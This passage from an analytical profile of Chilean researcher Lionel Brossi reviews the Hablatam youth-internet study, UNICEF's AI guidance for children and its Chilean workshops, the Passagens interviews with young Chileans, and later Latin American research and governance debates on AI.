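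In *Hablatam*, Albu, Cerqueira and colleagues (2020) explain how the method worked in Brazil. They decided against starting with ordinary interviews because these would have placed the interviewer's knowledge above the teenager's. Between February and August 2019, they held workshops in three schools in and around Rio de Janeiro, with 30 students from low-income families, 10 from lower-middle-class families and 14 at an expensive private school. Through games and group activities, the students produced a "dictionary" of the words they used for digital activities and showed how they would classify them. Two focus groups with other students then checked and extended the results.

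The researchers wrote a questionnaire based on this material and tested it in 19 interviews. In October 2019 they used it in a household survey of people aged 12 to 18 in eight large metropolitan areas and the Federal District. This order is sensible because a survey that uses adults' categories can easily miss what teenagers do. However, the second focus group was especially small, with only three girls from the private school.

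In the other four countries, the team held 20 workshops with more than 250 students and 16 ninety-minute focus groups with 107, according to Hablatam's *Informe final de investigación*. The students came from public or publicly subsidised schools in cities, mostly in marginalised communities, and the team did not claim that they represented their countries. Rural youth, one of the groups the organisers had singled out in 2016, were therefore largely absent.

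In all four countries, students mainly used the internet for social media, games and looking things up. There were some differences:

| Country | What stood out in the focus groups |
|---|---|
| Argentina | Less access to devices and connections than elsewhere, possibly because of who took part |
| Chile | More students with their own devices; Instagram clearly the favourite platform |
| Colombia | Students without internet at home shared a phone's connection or used a neighbour's Wi-Fi |
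| Uruguay | Games came first; students felt more exposed to risk on social media, and relatives were often involved |

Students struggled to connect the idea of content gaps with their own experience, even after the researchers gave examples and changed their questions. They talked instead about what stopped them from reaching content: no Wi-Fi at home, no device of their own, no mobile data, no money, too little storage or strict parents. The main gap they identified was material available only in English, such as tutorials and instructions for getting further in video games, but they did not consider it very important.

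This result is useful, although the team had not planned for it. Adults had chosen the topic, and the students' difficulty with it suggests that they did not see their problems that way. The gaps may still be important, because people rarely notice that they lack information they have never seen. A student who has never come across a good Spanish-language guide to scholarships, for example, is unlikely to report that one is missing.

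Hablatam researchers also distinguished knowing how to do something, such as playing a video game, from being able to use that knowledge to change a situation, such as by altering the game's software. They found little of the second ability and thought schools did little to develop it, since digital lessons often meant finding information and copying it into an assignment. But some students who could not pay for games or films had learned to pirate them or wanted to learn hacking. In those cases, a lack of money led to more advanced skills.

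The distinction is not entirely clear, because the researchers suggested elsewhere that playing a game to belong to a group of friends might also count as the more advanced skill. By that standard, many of their students had it, so the finding depends a good deal on how the skill is defined.

Students understood that pages used sensational stories to attract clicks. They could also describe ways to check news, such as asking a parent or teacher or seeing whether television news had reported it, but admitted that they often checked only when a story mattered to them. This partly qualifies Bonilla and Crovo's argument, because these students knew that someone was competing for their attention, even if they could not have explained how an algorithm chose their next video. Hablatam did not cover AI as a separate topic, so it cannot show how much they knew about it.

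The team had planned to discuss the results with students and teachers. After the pandemic closed schools, it instead interviewed eight school leaders and teachers and held two online meetings for school staff in December 2020. The change was understandable and gave the schools practical help with remote teaching, but students who had helped produce the evidence lost their planned role in interpreting it.

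### A research group at the University of Chile

Brossi and Ana María Castillo, a communication scholar who studies disinformation and the future of work, set up a research group on AI, called IA+SIC, at the University of Chile in about 2019. The name stands for artificial intelligence, society, information and communication. The approximate date comes from their description of the group, the Universidad de Chile's *Núcleo Inteligencia Artificial y Sociedad*, in which they wrote that it was a year old and discussed plans for 2021.

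They said they founded it because its members were already working on AI in journalism, education and employment, and because Chile was beginning to write rules for the technology. The government was preparing a national AI policy, and a commission led by Senator Guido Girardi had proposed its own strategy. Castillo and Brossi wanted a group that could study the effects of AI, monitor new systems and bring together officials, academics, companies and civil society around ethics and human rights.

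The group also set out to influence policy. In its first year or so, it contributed to Chile's AI strategy and ran workshops with young people for UNICEF's guidance on AI and children. The researchers could therefore present evidence before the rules were final, but their role as monitors became harder because they would later have to judge policies they had helped write.

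## Studies of young people and advice to institutions, 2020 to 2026

The workshops that Brossi's group ran for UNICEF were part of a larger project, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry, to write guidance for governments and companies on respecting children's rights in AI policies and products. UNICEF staff had reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found little about how AI might affect children. The few mentions of children's rights were mostly about education, health and privacy.

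UNICEF released a draft of its policy guidance on AI for children on 16 September 2020. The Berkman Klein Center's *Draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children* (2020) names four people from the Center who informed the draft: Cortesi, Gasser, Hasse and Ryan Budish, an assistant research director. Brossi is not among them. According to the acknowledgements in UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020), Cortesi and Gasser sat on the expert advisory board, which supported the project and contributed to the text, while Hasse and Budish gave their views during consultation and review. The draft built on the Center's 2019 briefing on youth and AI.

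UNICEF also held five workshops for experts, with more than 200 participants from 39 countries. The Latin American workshop took place in São Paulo in March 2020, according to UNICEF's *How can we build child-friendly AI in Latin America and the Caribbean?* (2020). Brossi's documented contribution was to the part of the consultation held with teenagers.

### The Chilean workshops

Shafika Isaacs, who wrote UNICEF's *Adolescent Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), thanked Brossi and UNICEF's Chilean office for recruiting adolescents and running the workshops in Chile. Of the 245 adolescents who took part in the project across five countries, 153 were Chilean.

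Because of the pandemic, the Chilean team had to use Zoom, while organisers in the other countries met their groups in person. This let it reach people aged 13 to 17 in 16 regions. The sessions ran for two hours a day from 20 to 23 July 2020. Participants answered polls, watched video stories and discussed case studies in small groups, with an AI expert present to explain difficult points. UNICEF's case studies included a chatbot that helps to diagnose illness, facial recognition for school security, and a system that selects university applicants.

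Most of the Chilean participants agreed that AI needs a lot of data, though a few pointed out that small neural networks can work with little. Some said they would give a system their own data to improve its results. They argued at length about whether AI could have a conscience, and most thought it could not yet. They also worried that algorithms would reinforce inequalities of gender, race and class.

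The online format let a girl in the far south join without travelling, but she needed a device and a connection that could carry video. The facilitators' enthusiasm for the format's reach rather obscures this limitation. At the face-to-face workshop in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, some adolescents had never heard of AI, while in Chile some had already designed AI applications at school. That contrast may partly reflect who was able to attend.

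Participants complained that adults often consulted them but did not let them decide anything. This complaint was especially strong in Chile and São Paulo, and one Chilean described the AI world as having "an adult-centric bias". The workshops were also a consultation, and the Chilean ones ended less than two months before the draft was published. UNICEF reported that the adolescents' views had shaped the draft, but the workshop report does not link any particular requirement to anything they said.

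### What the guidance requires

The draft is based on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. It groups children's rights under protection from harm, fair provision for their needs, and participation in making and using AI, and derives nine requirements from these. The third edition, published in 2025, has ten, according to UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*. The table matches the requirements by subject and gives their place in each list.

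| Requirement, shortened | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, oversight and compliance | – | 1 |
| Safety | 5 | 2 |
| Data protection and privacy | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 3 | 4 |
| Transparency, explanation and accountability | 6 | 5 |
| Knowledge of children's rights (2020); responsible practice that respects them (2025) | 7 | 6 |
| Development and wellbeing | 1 | 7 |
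| Inclusion of and for children | 2 | 8 |
| Preparing children for AI | 8 | 9 |
| A supportive environment for child-centred AI | 9 | 10 |

UNICEF does not present either list as a ranking, so the fall of inclusion from second place to eighth may mean little. The new first item in the 2025 edition, regulation and oversight, is more significant because it asks governments to place legal obligations on companies, which UNICEF's recommendations cannot do.

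Outside readers of the first draft wanted different changes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Feedback and Comments on UNICEF’s Draft Policy Guidance on AI* asked for more emphasis on children as active participants in developing AI, while a commentary on the Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI* called for more precaution. A government could do both, for example by keeping an untested tutoring program out of schools while students help test it. But the two aims conflict if precaution means adults make every decision until the product is safe.

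UNICEF published a second edition in 2021 and had governments and businesses test the guidance. The third edition addresses products and harms that the 2020 draft could hardly have covered in detail, including AI companions, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, child labour in the AI supply chain, environmental damage and armed conflict. It drew on a study of children and their caregivers in twelve countries. UNICEF's later *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) compares how six jurisdictions regulate chatbots and companions. There is no evidence that Brossi had a part in the later editions.

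### Student voices in education

Two years later, Brossi, Castillo and Cortesi (2022) made the complaint about adult bias central to a book chapter, *Student-centred requirements for the ethics of AI in education*. They started from the Beijing Consensus, a set of recommendations on AI and education that a UNESCO conference adopted in 2019. They argued that anyone who wants to use AI in education must hear and include students in its design, development, deployment and regulation. They wrote that considering only adults' perspectives can keep young people out of decisions that matter to their own futures.

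They added that participation has to recognise that students have multiple identities and voices. One articulate student on a committee would not satisfy this condition. The chapter also offers recommendations on method, based on student-centred design and research in Latin America.

The argument is strongest on design and deployment, because students know things about school that a software company does not. Suppose a school buys a program that flags pupils who are falling behind by counting late homework. A pupil could explain that several classmates share one phone at home, which may make their homework late. She would be less able to check whether the program leaks data, so her school would still need someone with the technical skill to do that.

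The case is harder when students want something that adults think is bad for them. In a later survey by two of the same researchers, a 13-year-old girl wanted robots to grade her work because teachers make mistakes. Her teachers might reply that grading shows them what she has misunderstood. A duty to include her requires the school to hear her reasons, but it does not determine whose view prevails. The Chilean teenagers had complained about this same gap between consultation and decision.

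### Thirty young Chileans

That survey appeared in the Brazilian journal *Passagens*. *Chilean Youth's Perspectives Towards AI and Robots* (Brossi, Castillo Hinojosa and Takahashi, 2023) reports structured interviews with 30 young people. Toshie Takahashi, of Waseda University in Tokyo, is also a Faculty Associate of the Berkman Klein Center and directs Project GenZAI, which compares what young people in different countries think of AI. The project began in 2021 with Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, and has included Chile and four other countries since 2022.

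The article gives no dates for the interviews. They probably took place between 2022, when the project expanded, and 14 May 2023, when the journal received the manuscript. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so some or all of the respondents may never have used it.

The questions covered society and the respondent's own life in 2050, attitudes to AI and robots, the use of both for social good, and how people might learn about and adapt to the technology. Most respondents knew little about AI. They tended to think of robots as physical machines and of AI as something less tangible, such as an algorithm, and several drew on films.

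The young people were broadly enthusiastic, within limits. They would accept a robot that moved hospital patients, cooked for elderly people or helped a student revise, but they wanted humans to supervise it and to keep the work that needs empathy. Many thought a robot might grade more consistently than a teacher, but they did not want one choosing who gets into university, because they felt marks show only part of who an applicant is. The researchers used "human-centered" technology to describe this preference for keeping a human in charge.

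Respondents cared about the planet and hoped that technology would help it, with electric cars, machines that sort rubbish, and inventions that end droughts. This is closer to optimism about technology than to worry about its environmental footprint. The abstract reports strong concern about how these technologies "may affect the environment", which suggests worry about the electricity and water that AI uses, but the results contain nothing so specific.

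There are other reasons to read the study cautiously:

- The abstract gives the age range as 12 to 23. The method section gives it as 12 to 17 and puts everyone in primary or secondary education, yet the article quotes people aged 21 and 23.
- All the respondents lived in cities, so the study has the same gap as Hablatam, which also missed rural youth.
- The researchers wrote of "most" and "some" participants without giving numbers.
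- They used ChatGPT to improve the transcriptions and translations. They said this did not alter the meaning, but a 12-year-old boy now explains that "my desire for such advanced technology stems from my belief" that it can save time.

The last point matters to researchers who wanted to hear young people in their own words, as the Hablatam team did when it asked students to write a dictionary. It would matter little in a study of opinions alone.

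Thirty interviews can show that some young Chileans hold a view and what reasons they might give for it, but not how common the view is. If 20 of the 30 had been enthusiastic, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to about four-fifths, even with a random sample of all young Chileans. The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers called the study exploratory, listed the small sample among its limits and asked for larger studies.

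### After ChatGPT

Later research describes young people who use AI routinely. For *Navigating Ambivalence* (2025), researchers at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile surveyed 170 of the roughly 300 students enrolled in the first three years of an engineering programme at a Chilean public university in 2024. They found that 73.5% used AI, mainly to save time, understand concepts and improve their work. The students were positive overall but worried about plagiarism, becoming dependent on the tools and getting wrong answers.

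Young people start using AI long before university. UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world* reports that 37% of children aged 9 to 11 in Argentina had used ChatGPT to find information. In Brazil, seven in ten secondary school students who use the internet had used generative AI for schoolwork. For *Mexican youth on AI*, Gutiérrez Gutiérrez, Mendoza Zaragoza and Herrera Corona surveyed 560 students aged 11 to 15 in Mexico, nearly nineteen times as many people as in the Chilean study.

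*Teenagers' and Young People's Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, a December 2025 review of recent research, found enthusiasm for AI in learning alongside concern about ethics, society and jobs. The 30 Chileans had said much the same, which gives their answers some support. But the worries have become more practical. In the *Passagens* interviews, a student could wonder whether a robot might one day replace her teacher, while the engineering students had to decide whether a chatbot's answer was correct before handing in their work.

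Access has also changed but remains unequal. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports that up to half of the children surveyed used AI, with lower use in lower-income countries. Children were more than three times as likely as their parents or caregivers to use it. Many of the adolescents in UNICEF's 2020 workshops had wanted parents to play a crucial part in reducing the risks, but this is harder to rely on when parents who have never used a chatbot will struggle to tell their children when to distrust one.

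### Brossi's present roles

According to the Berkman Klein Center, Brossi directs the Fractal AI Lab at the University of Chile, which studies AI alongside digital media, creativity and youth. He also belongs to HEMISPHERES, a network under the European Union's Erasmus+ programme. ScholarLink's *Dr. Lionel Brossi* describes it as a consortium of universities, civil society groups, policymakers and companies in Latin America and Europe. He has advised UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and UNICEF, and served on an expert mission on AI for Colombia. He performs electronic music under the name UNLIO, and his sound art deals partly with the agency of machines.

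His seat on TikTok's safety advisory council for Latin America is the role most open to question. TikTok has set up such councils since 2020 and counted nine regional ones by August 2024 (TikTok, 2024). When it announced its Asia-Pacific council, it said it had deliberately chosen experts with "strong independent opinions", according to Adgully's *TikTok announces new Safety Advisory Council For APAC*. The Latin American council also includes Carlos Cortes, a Colombian lawyer who once managed public policy for Twitter in Spanish-speaking Latin America, according to Blue Owl Group's *Carlos Cortes*.

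There is a good case for accepting a seat on such a council. Google changed its results for suicide searches in Chile after a local foundation raised the problem, and a council gives people with local knowledge a regular way to raise such problems. Brossi has spent years asking Latin American teenagers how they use social media. He would be a sensible person to ask if a dangerous challenge were spreading among Chilean 13-year-olds in slang that TikTok's moderators did not understand.

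The argument against advising TikTok is that the company chooses whom to invite and what to do with the advice. It can cite its advisers as proof that it takes safety seriously even when it ignores them. Brossi also studies platform governance, and a scholar who values his access to a company may soften his criticism without noticing. Palenzuela Fundora had already wanted the 2019 book to challenge technology companies more sharply.

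His role advising TikTok seems defensible if its terms are public. Readers of his research would want to know whether TikTok pays him, what he may say about the meetings and whether the company has ever changed anything as a result. His profile lists the seat but not its terms, and there is no public evidence of what he has advised.

His most recent public position on AI is in an open letter to the candidates for rector of the University of Chile, the Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria's *La Inteligencia Artificial como Dimensión Estratégica de la Universidad de Chile* (2026). He signed it in March 2026 as director of his lab, along with 49 other academics and staff. The signatories complain that AI was almost absent from the campaign and propose eight subjects for debate, including the university's own AI research, training, ethics and law, the environment and public value.

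Two of the eight are close to his earlier work. One is dependence on private platforms, which the signatories linked to the university's autonomy and its control of data. Brossi and Dodds had raised a similar concern in 2019 about a few foreign companies controlling infrastructure. The other is the effect of AI on young people's cognitive abilities, which the signatories called urgent, although none of them signed as a student. They also welcomed differences between optimists and critics, so Brossi's signature shows that he wanted the debate, but not necessarily that he agreed with every line.

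The 2026 thesis *Uso de sistemas chatbots para la detección y prevención del suicidio* suggests another current interest. It examines how young people interact with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and whether these chatbots could recognise signs of suicidal thinking in what someone types and support prevention. Brossi's is the only name in the University of Chile's catalogue entry, but he is very unlikely to be the author, because the thesis is for the professional title of journalist, which, according to ANID, he has held since 2004. He probably supervised it, since the entry has a field for an adviser and he has been an associate researcher at a Chilean centre on youth mental health.

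The subject is more pressing than it was in 2017, when the health group in Rio discussed chatbots. UNICEF Innocenti found that about one in ten children asked AI for advice about their worries. A teenager may therefore tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts even if no one has designed it to respond well.

Brossi is not known to have commented publicly on severe or catastrophic risks from AI, such as its use to make biological weapons or a loss of human control over it. The open letter does not mention them either. His published work is about education, inclusion, wellbeing and the power of companies, so he may have been silent more because these risks are outside his field than because he considers them unimportant.

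### The Global South in AI governance by late 2026

In February 2026 India hosted an international AI summit. The Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South* calls it the first major global AI gathering in the Global South, which is accurate only if the 2017 symposium in Rio does not count as major. The summit shifted attention from the most advanced models to how governments and societies could use AI. At a later webinar on its results, Beatriz Vasconcellos of Brazil's presidency said that sovereignty over AI meant control of data, operations, technology and governance. Robyn Scott, who runs a company that works with public servants, said that only about 26% of those implementing AI in the public sector reported understanding their government's ethical rules for it. The summit gave emerging economies more say over the agenda, but ministries will find it hard to question suppliers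 if their staff do not understand these rules.

Latin Americans are also taking part in the debate about the most serious risks. Loreto Bravo, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told a Chilean programme in October 2026 that the main dangers came from malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to El Mostrador's *Experta ONU, Loreto Bravo y riesgos de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), she called for more research on defensive systems and for control over the release of new models. Chile can fund the research itself, but control over releases depends mostly on the United States and China, where the leading developers are. As a panel member, she can advise on those decisions but not make them.
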